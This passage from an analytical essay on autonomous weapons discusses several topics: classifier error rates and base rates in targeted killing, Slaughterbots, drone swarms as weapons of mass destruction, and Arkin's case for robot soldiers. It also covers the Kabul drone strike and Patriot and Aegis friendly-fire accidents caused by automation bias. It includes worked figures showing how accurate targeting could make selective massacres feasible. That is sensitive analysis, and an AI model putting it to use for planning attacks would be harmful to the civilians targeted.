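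Selective killing lies between these cases, and the base rate matters here too. The table applies the earlier formula to two hypothetical classifiers. The weaker one marks 80% of the attacker's intended targets and 20% of everyone else, while the better one marks 90% and 2%.

| Whom the attacker wants to kill | Their share of the population | Others among those marked, weaker classifier | Others among those marked, better classifier |
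|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters hiding in a city | 0.5% | 98% | 82% |
| An ethnic minority | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Males aged 12 to 60 | About a third | 33% | 4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The lawful user has the hardest task because fighters are so rare, while someone using the better classifier to kill males aged 12 to 60 would make few mistakes. Real error rates would differ between the rows, but this would also help the murderer, because a man's age is easier to see than his allegiance. A classifier could therefore become good enough for a massacre well before it was good enough for lawful use in a city.

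Much better classifiers would reduce accidental deaths, but they would also let a ruler kill chosen opponents and few other people. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.01% would reduce civilian deaths in the first row of the earlier swarm example from about 3,000 to about 20. Now suppose a ruler wants to use drones that recognise faces to kill 1,000 opponents in a city of a million. At a false positive rate of 2%, the drones would mark 900 of the opponents and about 20,000 other people. At 0.01%, they would mark the same 900 and only about 100 others.

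Even a murderous ruler has reasons to spare people outside the group he targets, such as supporters, workers and the families of soldiers. On the podcast, Kallenborn said that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the wind could carry them back onto their own side or onto civilians. He worries that drones able to deliver them precisely would remove this reason for restraint. Accurate targeting could also weaken legal caution. Russell told the Lords that states have been slow to introduce autonomous weapons partly because they fear breaking the laws of war, above all by misidentifying civilians. Accurate classifiers would make lawful armies more willing to buy the weapons, and if factories then made them in large numbers, other buyers could get them too.

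A classifier can select people only by what its sensors or records show. A face is an unreliable guide to ethnicity, and Future of Life Institute's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* notes that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. Human killers have had the same difficulty. In Rwanda in 1994, militias at roadblocks checked identity cards that stated the holder's ethnic group. An attacker with drones would probably also rely on records, such as addresses and photographs, so the danger depends on the data a government holds as well as the quality of its weapons.

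### *Slaughterbots*

By 2017 Russell had addressed diplomats and helped launch an open letter that thousands of AI researchers signed, but journalists still illustrated the subject with pictures of the Terminator. He thought that these pictures made the weapons look like science fiction and that they suggested the danger was a machine that became conscious and hated people. He told Crowder (2017) that he had written a one-page outline for a short film, although little of it survived. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, paid for the film, *Slaughterbots*, which premiered at the UN weapons talks that November.

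The film opens with a sales presentation in which the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and kills with a small explosive charge. He claims that $25 million worth of these drones could kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use the drones, which work as advertised, against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Kallenborn quotes Russell as saying that the film was meant to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

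The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. The Russian ambassador to the talks angrily replied that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an op-ed excerpted by CNAS (2017), an American think tank. *Slaughterbots* makes Russell's argument easy to understand, but it gives no evidence that anyone could build such drones in large numbers or get them past defences.

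### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn examined whether Russell was right to call such swarms weapons of mass destruction. Definitions were little help, since one researcher had found 20 in use within the US government alone. Kallenborn therefore asked why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate class, and found three reasons: the harm they can do, the moral objections to them and the unusual ways they kill.

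Kallenborn concludes that armed drone swarms that move and choose targets by themselves are weapons of mass destruction, though less lethal than the traditional kinds. He thinks swarms can do enough harm to qualify, because 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually any threshold for mass casualties. They don't qualify by how they kill, since most would use ordinary explosives or bullets. On moral grounds, he includes only the autonomous armed swarms, because he thinks they cannot yet tell civilians from soldiers well enough.

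His argument about harm is too broad, since 10,000 piloted aircraft with large bombs would also pass any threshold. Russell's point about the number of people needed better explains what would be new about a swarm.

Kallenborn's moral argument is even harder to combine with Russell's. Kallenborn objects to swarms because they cannot discriminate between people, while Russell fears what they could do if they gained that ability. Kallenborn accepts that better technology might one day allow a swarm to tell civilians from soldiers, and his moral reason for the label would then no longer apply. But the same technology might also help a swarm kill the members of one ethnic group and spare everyone else. A test based on whether the weapon can discriminate would not cover such an attack, because the wrong lies in the attacker's choice of victims.

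### Whether massacres need willing killers

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. A ruler with millions or billions of armed drones would not face those limits. His main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He returned to the subject in March, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). Russell made a similar point in 2016, writing that autonomous weapons suit repression because they are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy".

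History only partly supports this argument. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians murdered hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Many of the killers used machetes and clubs. The organisers needed many participants and found them. Mass killing from a distance was also possible before autonomous weapons. The atomic bomb that one aircraft's crew dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians, by Kallenborn's figures.

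Soldiers have also refused orders to act against civilians. In Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. A military court sent him to prison, and troops under other officers went into the city and killed at least hundreds of people.

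Moscow and Beijing differed partly in whether the leaders could replace the people who refused. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing an order to kill, independently of the others. If an attack depends on five particular people, all five will comply 77% of the time. If it depends on a hundred particular people, all of them will comply less than 1% of the time. But if the organisers can replace anyone who refuses, they need to ask only about 105 people to find a hundred who will comply. Actual refusals are not independent, since one officer's example can sway others and fear can make them all comply.

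The need for willing killers is therefore a weak protection against a government with many committed followers, as in Rwanda. It is a stronger protection against rulers who depend on a few units they do not fully trust. Those rulers would gain most from autonomous weapons, as would small groups that could never recruit an army. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies on their own people, but Amodei fears that tools needing so few operators could get around them.

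Some people would still have to cooperate, but many of them might not know what they were helping to do. A technician who charges batteries or loads a file of photographs can't refuse to take part in a massacre that nobody has told him about. Engineers have an earlier chance to refuse, when they are asked to build the weapons. Russell told the Lords that the most talented AI researchers will not work on such weapons, and he called this the biggest practical problem for a government that wanted them. But once a factory is producing the weapons, an engineer's refusal no longer prevents anyone from using them.

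A plot that needs only a dozen people also has fewer members who might betray it. Kallenborn recalled a member of al-Qaeda who testified against the group, angry that it had not paid for his wife's caesarean section.

### Who would give the order, and what might deter them

Governments are the most obvious candidates, because they have the money and some have killed civilians on this scale before. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Kallenborn cites the firebombing of Dresden, Syria's chemical attacks and several African genocides as cases in which concern for civilians did not stop states. He adds that Iraq sought civilian casualties because a terrified population was less of a threat to the regime.

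Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. His list concerns the use of AI to take or keep power, including through surveillance and propaganda, so it isn't a forecast of who would order a massacre. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company competes to build the most capable AI and supplies it to American defence and intelligence agencies, though his list includes companies like his own.

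Terrorists are less likely to cause mass harm in this way, even by Russell's account. He expects attacks with 20 or 30 drones, perhaps over a football stadium, to kill around ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb, which he says kills 50 to 100. Such an attack would be terrible but fall short of mass harm. He told the Lords that human pilots would be more effective in small attacks for the foreseeable future, and that Islamic State could not have set up a factory to make millions of autonomous weapons.

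Terrorists would therefore have to buy or steal weapons that someone else had mass-produced. Kallenborn thinks the most advanced swarms would spread slowly. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had perhaps a billion dollars, yet a member who fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin came out unharmed. Russell replied that no company sells biological or chemical weapons to such groups, but companies already sell autonomous drones, such as Turkey's Kargu-2.

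Deterrence offers some protection against deliberate massacres but none against software faults. It works less well if nobody can tell who attacked. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, in *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, warn that small robots could "anonymously kill thousands". Kallenborn's 2020 study argues nearly the opposite, that swarms lack stealth and will appeal mainly to attackers who don't mind being identified, or who want to be. On the podcast a year later, he described how a terrorist could launch a drone from a pickup truck and leave before it arrived, but he expected crashed drones to give investigators useful evidence. Russell was less hopeful, because a weapon bought on the open market can be traced to its maker but not necessarily to its user.

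Both men could be right about attacks of different sizes. Twenty drones fit in a van and might leave few clues. An attacker who wants 10,000 has to buy, store and transport them, and each stage may leave records and witnesses. Attackers would therefore find it hardest to stay anonymous in the attacks that could cause mass harm, unless the weapons had become so common that a purchase of 10,000 attracted no attention.

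A state that attacks another with a swarm also risks nuclear retaliation. Amodei isn't sure this threat will last, because very capable AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. But even a reliable nuclear deterrent would do little to protect people whose own government was killing them. They would have to hope that foreign governments punished their government.

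Kallenborn thinks that calling autonomous swarms weapons of mass destruction would make other countries more likely to punish their use. He cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans wanted the United States to be involved militarily in Syria's civil war, but 63% would support it if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. But President Obama, who had warned Syria against using chemical weapons, decided not to intervene after it used them. President Trump ordered strikes after further chemical attacks in April 2018, nearly six years after Obama's warning.

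## The case that automated targeting would reduce wrongful killing

People who fear errors or massacres judge automated weapons by the harm they could do. A third group compares these weapons with the soldiers and officers who choose targets now. Some of those soldiers and officers kill civilians because they are frightened, tired, angry or mistaken. If software killed civilians less often, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

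### How soldiers behave

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army partly funded, is the best-known defender of this view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects machines to behave better than people in battle, though not perfectly.

Much of Arkin's evidence about people comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged property. 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. That fits Arkin's claim that emotion leads to abuse, but the figures he cites don't include a rate of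 wrongful killing, so it is hard to say how well a machine would have to perform to do better.

Arkin also cites a finding that weakens this case. American interviews with 400 men during the Second World War found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have questioned the figure. If it is even roughly right, many people are reluctant to kill, and their reluctance has probably saved civilians as well as enemy soldiers. A machine without rage would also lack this reluctance. In Horowitz's example, a soldier spares an enemy who seems about to surrender, whereas a robot would follow its orders and shoot.

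### Why a machine could afford to wait

Arkin's best argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Suppose a sentry sees a stranger who is a fighter with probability *p*. Let *K* be how bad it would be to kill a civilian, and *L* how bad it would be to let a fighter go. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

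A sentry who may be the fighter's next victim has good reason to make *L* large. If he sets it equal to *K*, he fires once he is more than 50% sure that his target is a fighter. If only a machine is at risk, and *L* is a ninth of *K*, the machine should fire only when that probability is above 90%. This formula, which Arkin doesn't use, shows why he thinks robots could follow a rule of "first-do-no-harm".

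The formula also shows two limits. A commander who badly wants to stop a fighter can set *L* high for a machine as well. And remotely piloted drones already provide much of the benefit, because they keep pilots out of danger without letting software choose whom to kill.

Arkin also expects machines to combine information from many sensors faster than a person could, and to report abuses that soldiers would keep quiet about. He hopes they would avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress force new information to fit what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Some of the crew believed that an enemy fighter was diving towards them, while the ship's computers recorded it climbing. A program that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake. But trained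 programs can also misjudge what they detect by relying on misleading patterns from their training, as Shaya's networks did when they recognised vehicles by the ground around them.

Arkin heavily qualifies his claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. His prototype had run only in simulation, and engineers had yet to solve basic problems such as recognising people who are out of the fight. He envisaged robots doing narrow tasks alongside human soldiers in wars between states, and ruled out early use in counterinsurgency, where fighters hide among civilians. He thought armies might have a moral duty to use the robots if they proved better than people, but he supported a moratorium in the meantime. He has also said that he is "not averse" to a ban if the weapons can't reduce civilian deaths.

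His comparison leaves out some of the reasons people kill civilians. His own list includes revenge and recklessness, which a machine would lack, but also genocide, punishment and the belief that killing civilians helps to win wars. He says these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence, but a commander who thinks this way can enter civilians as targets, and the machine needs no motive of its own. Removing the soldier's anger would therefore do least to prevent planned massacres.

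### Hitting a target and choosing it

Governments have made a similar case at the UN talks. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists ways autonomous functions could protect civilians, such as munitions that disarm themselves and robots that scout ahead so that troops under fire have less need to shoot back at once. It also cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years with hundreds of sorties and bombs before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads, so they kill fewer people nearby.

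But a person had already chosen the bridge as the target. Guidance makes a bomb more likely to hit its target, so if a commander has mistaken a wedding for a meeting of fighters, it makes the bomb more likely to kill the guests.

The paper deals briefly with mistaken choices, accepting that commanders may misidentify civilians in good faith. It suggests that AI could search hours of surveillance video and leave analysts more time for judgement. It also lists "automating target identification, tracking, selection, and engagement" among the ways to reduce risks to civilians. The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020) repeats that suggestion. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2024) is more cautious. It argues that better evidence and analysis could protect civilians, but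 rules out weapons that operate without appropriate human involvement.

None of these documents compares civilian deaths with and without automated target selection. GCSP (2024), a Geneva security policy foundation, said at the talks that there was already "clear evidence" that AI-enabled targeting does not mean fewer civilian casualties.

### Why CNA rated the risks low

Larry Lewis had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan before he began working on AI for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) examined four common fears: that AI will destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons break the law because they offend the public conscience, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they can't tell civilians from combatants. He concluded that the real risk behind these fears is low, as measured by outcomes such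 as civilian casualties and friendly fire.

Lewis reached this conclusion by argument, without measuring how often autonomous weapons make mistakes. He compared each fear with the technology of the time and with the way armies control force. An army tests a weapon, reviews its legality, trains its operators and sets rules for its use. If a weapon can tell a missile from an airliner but not an insurgent from a local man with a gun, the army should approve it only for air defence. Lewis's low rating depends on armies following these procedures, even in a long war that is going badly.

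Lewis also asked how accurate a weapon has to be. He rejected perfection, the standard he attributed to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, because human soldiers don't meet it. He preferred a test from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, that a machine must pose less risk to civilians than a soldier would. Greater accuracy would not satisfy everyone. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* finds the case that such weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to justify a ban.

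In answer to *Slaughterbots*, he argued that the film made no case for a new treaty, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians in a war and don't apply when a government murders its own citizens in peacetime. In March 2026 the United States and Russia still held that existing law was enough, while several states wanted binding language on human judgement and control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). But Russell worries that somebody will carry out such an attack, and its illegality may not stop them.

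The low risk rating also dates from 2018. When Lewis wrote, no weapon had yet needed the senior review that the Pentagon requires for some autonomous systems. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and say that some can identify particular people by their faces. The rating is a poor guide to the risk from such weapons.

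Lewis's warnings and proposals have held up better. He worried about "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people in Pakistan because they seemed to match the signs of a militant group, without knowing who they were. Some of the dead were noncombatants, including hostages. Machine learning could make such targeting harder to check, and he wanted policy to rule it out. He suggested using AI to catch misidentifications, which he called a significant cause of civilian casualties, and to watch a target area for signs that the estimate of civilian harm was too low.

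Lewis also wanted armies to learn from their own records. In Afghanistan, analysts examined several hundred incidents and identified their causes. Commanders changed their tactics, and their forces caused fewer civilian casualties over time. The studies also found that drones were more likely to cause civilian casualties there than crewed aircraft. Drone pilots were in no danger and could watch a target for hours, two of the advantages that Arkin expects robots to have. The difference may have come from the missions or the training, and people still chose the targets. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a calmer and better-informed attacker will kill fewer civilians. Lewis proposed making such comparisons routine for autonomous weapons, and argued that if they proved safer, the laws of war might oblige armies to use them.

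### Kabul, August 2021

An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that people far from danger can still kill the wrong person. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. US intelligence warned of another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed such a car for about eight hours. They saw it stop at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State, and saw men load containers that the crews took for explosives. When the driver reached a courtyard, they fired a missile.

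The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group and was coming home with containers of water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first said it had stopped an attack, then admitted the mistake in September. In November the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the laws of war. He also found that the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though a viewer could easily have missed the child.

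Software that searched every frame for people, not just the area around the car, might have detected the child, and a warning two minutes before launch would have left time to stop. Software could also have estimated how many innocent drivers would look just as suspicious. Suppose Kabul had 1,000 white Corollas and one carried a bomb. If the bomber had a 90% chance of behaving suspiciously and each of the other drivers had a 2% chance, about 20 innocent drivers would have looked like the bomber. Comparing Ahmadi's stops with a map of aid groups' offices might have suggested another reason for them.

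The containers would have been much harder to identify, because a container of water looks much like one of explosives from above. A program trained on analysts' past judgements would probably repeat their assumptions. An autonomous weapon sent to find a white Corolla carrying heavy containers might have attacked Ahmadi hours earlier.

In the Kabul strike, the corrections that look plausible would all have given the crew a reason to hold fire. A program that can only warn against an attack can't choose a target, although people may take less care if they expect it to catch their mistakes. The strike is therefore a better argument for decision-support software than for weapons that choose their own targets.

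### More attacks and more wars

Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the protection of civilians perhaps the most serious argument for autonomous weapons. But his point that accuracy per strike doesn't measure the number of strikes applies here too. If the error rate halves and attacks rise tenfold, wrongful deaths rise fivefold, provided each error kills as many people as before. The error rate would have to fall by 90% to cancel out the tenfold rise.

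Attacks would not necessarily increase. The Thanh Hoa bridge shows that accuracy can reduce them, because an army that destroys a bridge at the first attempt needn't come back. But this assumes a fixed list of targets. The list would grow if cheap weapons made it worthwhile to attack people who had not been worth a pilot's time, or if software found targets faster than analysts had.

A low average error rate also doesn't rule out a rare disaster, because copies of one program lack the variety that Scharre sees in people and could all make the same mistake at once. Robotaxi safety records don't rule out that kind of failure in robotaxis either.

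Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the number of wars matters too. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons do not increase civilian casualties compared with conventional war, which they call optimistic. They worry that a government that loses fewer soldiers faces less opposition at home, which makes it easier to invade a weaker country. Between equal powers, they expect more small clashes, some of which could escalate. If each war killed 30% fewer civilians but wars became 50% more common, total civilian deaths would rise by 5%. The problem would get worse as the weapons improved, because better weapons could replace more soldiers.

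Critics who warn that automated targeting would lead to more wars do not estimate how many more. Horowitz notes that artillery and air power once raised similar fears. Many of the extra deaths would come from lawful attacks, so the harm these critics describe is wider than wrongful killing. But that harm would arise even if Arkin is right about how robots would behave in battle.

Their main remedy is to require a significant number of human soldiers on the battlefield. This conflicts with Arkin's best argument, that a robot can wait because no soldier's life depends on it shooting first. The danger to soldiers gives their government a reason to avoid war, but in combat it also gives the soldiers a reason to fire before they are sure.

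## Whether people stop the errors of automated weapons

Requiring a person to approve each attack creates what Scharre calls a "natural fail-safe", but this limits the damage a weapon can do only if that person notices that something is wrong.

Suppose a drone with four missiles has a fault that makes every target it proposes a wrong one. The controller spots each bad proposal with probability *d*, and grounds the drone the first time he does. The expected number of wrong attacks is then

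(1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + (1 − *d*)³ + (1 − *d*)⁴.

A controller who spots half of the bad proposals allows about 0.9 wrong attacks on average, while one who spots a tenth allows 3.1, not much fewer than the four the drone would make by itself. In practice *d*, the chance of spotting a bad proposal, would probably rise after the first wrong attack, once the controller saw whom he had killed.

Air defence crews have the longest experience of overseeing automated weapons, because they have worked with automated target identification since the 1980s. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis system among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft while people were in charge of them.

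### A Tornado over Kuwait

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how one crew came to fire at a Royal Air Force jet returning from Iraq.

In the early hours of 23 March, the Tornado began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, when they should have used the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria, so a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

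The battery's equipment then sent the track an "identification friend or foe" signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically with a code. The Tornado's transponder did not reply. It had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off from the wider picture of the airspace, but people still made the decision to fire.

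The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), perhaps because he counts from a different moment. The crew fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted within the rules and in "perceived self-defense".

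The British inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous to the crew, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. Arkin hopes to remove this kind of fear by taking soldiers out of danger, but the fear can also affect a soldier whose job is to check the machine.

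### An F/A-18 over Karbala

A few days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. Any changes the army had made after losing the Tornado did not prevent Patriot missiles from shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This time the crews were in touch with one another. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the military's account. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and thought it was the target. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

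How much more confident they should have become depends on whether the two radars could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and that a radar mistakes one flight in 1,000 for a missile but never misses a real one. For each real missile, it also reports four friendly aircraft as missiles, so a report has a 20% chance of being right. If a second radar reports the same thing, the chance rises to 99.6% if its mistakes are independent of the first radar's, but stays at 20% if whatever fools one radar always fools the other.

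False radar tracks may well have fooled both batteries. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, recounts an explanation by Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT. When Patriot radars close together follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that look like ballistic missiles. Postol called this an informed guess, and the military's summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. If he was right, the second battery's radar helped create the evidence that seemed to confirm the first battery's report.

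### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The 4,000-to-1 ratio in that example is a real figure from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days the board examined, and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With around 60 batteries tracking aircraft, the board, like Scharre, put the number of chances for a mistake in the millions.

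Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds like a good record. But by Hawley's count American batteries fired at only 11 targets, and two of them were friendly, or 18%. The share is so high for the same reason that a good classifier marks mostly civilians on a road with few fighters. (Ding gives 25%, or three out of 12, but that includes the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at.)

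The board judged that the batteries had also succeeded in eight of their nine engagements with ballistic missiles, and probably in the ninth. None of the missiles did any damage. The board thought that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, but that it had suited Iraq badly, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. That advice is easier to follow when missiles arrive one at a time than in the mass attack for which the army wanted automation.

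### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the USS Vincennes, the cruiser in Arkin's example, misread correct information from the ship's computer. In July 1988 the ship was in Iranian waters, investigating reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships, when a plane appeared on its radar. About four minutes later the crew decided to fire, and their two missiles killed all 290 people aboard the plane, which was an airliner. According to Ding, the Navy's inquiry, the Fogarty report, established that the Aegis computer system correctly showed the plane climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending.

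Why they reported this is less certain. The display gave the plane's altitude but did not show whether the plane was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pushed for an indicator of climb and descent in the 1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers answered that the screen had little room, that operators might have too much to read, that the radar's measurements of height were too coarse, and that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator.

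A later thesis by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, offers another explanation. Aegis gives each target a number, and the airliner began as 4474. The computer may then have switched the airliner to a number that another American warship had entered, and given 4474 to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. Alternatively, an operator may have read the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude. The official explanation was stress and the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin hopes machines would avoid. All of these explanations could be partly right, but only the accuracy of the altitude data is well established.

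The Navy's tests of Aegis were unlikely to reveal how crews would cope in combat, because test crews had help that the crew of the Vincennes did not. Government auditors reported soon after the accident that test crews could work out roughly where and when the next threat would appear, and what kind it would be.

Better displays and decades of experience have not ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024 another cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The Navy's investigators blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversights,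 and found that the captain poorly understood what was happening.

### The Oerlikon gun

People had even less chance to intervene in an accident in South Africa. During an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground in October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired on the soldiers near it, killing nine. Early press reports mentioned a possible computer fault, but the military later blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. The military's explanation is better supported, since the computer fault was only ever suspected. Software did not mistake the soldiers for a target in either account, so the accident is poor evidence about targeting errors.

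It does show how little time a person may have. The gun's two barrels together fire about 18 shells a second, so if someone had taken five seconds to reach a switch, the gun would already have fired about 90.

### Why crews trust the screen

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, was troubled by what he called his crews' "absolute trust in automation" and asked Hawley's laboratory how it had come about. Psychologists call such trust automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies.

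Hawley traces it to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but its developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made users more confident that it would never confuse a plane with a missile. Crews trained largely through fixed drills, and Army investigators called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), skills had also faded because officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had less practice at tracking everything else in the sky.

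People are worse at catching a system's errors when the system is rarely wrong. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who always agrees with it is also right 999 times in 1,000, so no one can tell from his record that he has stopped checking. He also gets almost no practice at refusing, although the army put him there for the rare case in which he should.

After the war the Army revised Patriot's software and planned to move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. It tested both changes in the field in 2006. Hawley, whose team watched the preparations, reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had again been poorly trained, so the test could not show how well the new arrangement would work with properly trained crews. But the Army's evaluators concluded that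 operators needed more than the standard training to use the new software. Crews were still an unreliable check three years after the deaths in Iraq, even though the problem was well known.

Some of the British recommendations, which relied less on a Patriot crew noticing anything, called for a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way it could fail. If the Tornado's pilot had known that his transponder wasn't working, he could have followed the procedures for flying without one.

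### Three explanations of the Patriot shootdowns

Normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresees (complexity), and one problem leads to the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet the demands of both, because tightly coupled systems need central control to keep small mishaps from spreading, while complex systems need people on the spot who can use their own judgement. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

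The theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, if ghost tracks caused the mistake. Two radars that each worked as designed would have combined to show a missile that did not exist, and having more people watch the screens made them more certain it was real. The theory fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

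High-reliability theorists are more hopeful about people. They studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. These organisations learn from small failures, defer to experienced operators whatever their rank, and let them depart from procedure in an emergency. The Patriot force did little of this. It put inexperienced people in key positions and taught them routines.

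Ding, a political scientist, doubts that better crews would have made much difference to Patriot's errors, because crews had so little time and information. The British finding about the Tornado is evidence against this. A crew that knew which missiles Iraq had, and had practised recognising false alarms, would have had reason to hesitate, and a short delay would probably have been enough to avoid shooting down the aircraft. But the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew if the threat had been real, so their training would have had to cover when to wait.

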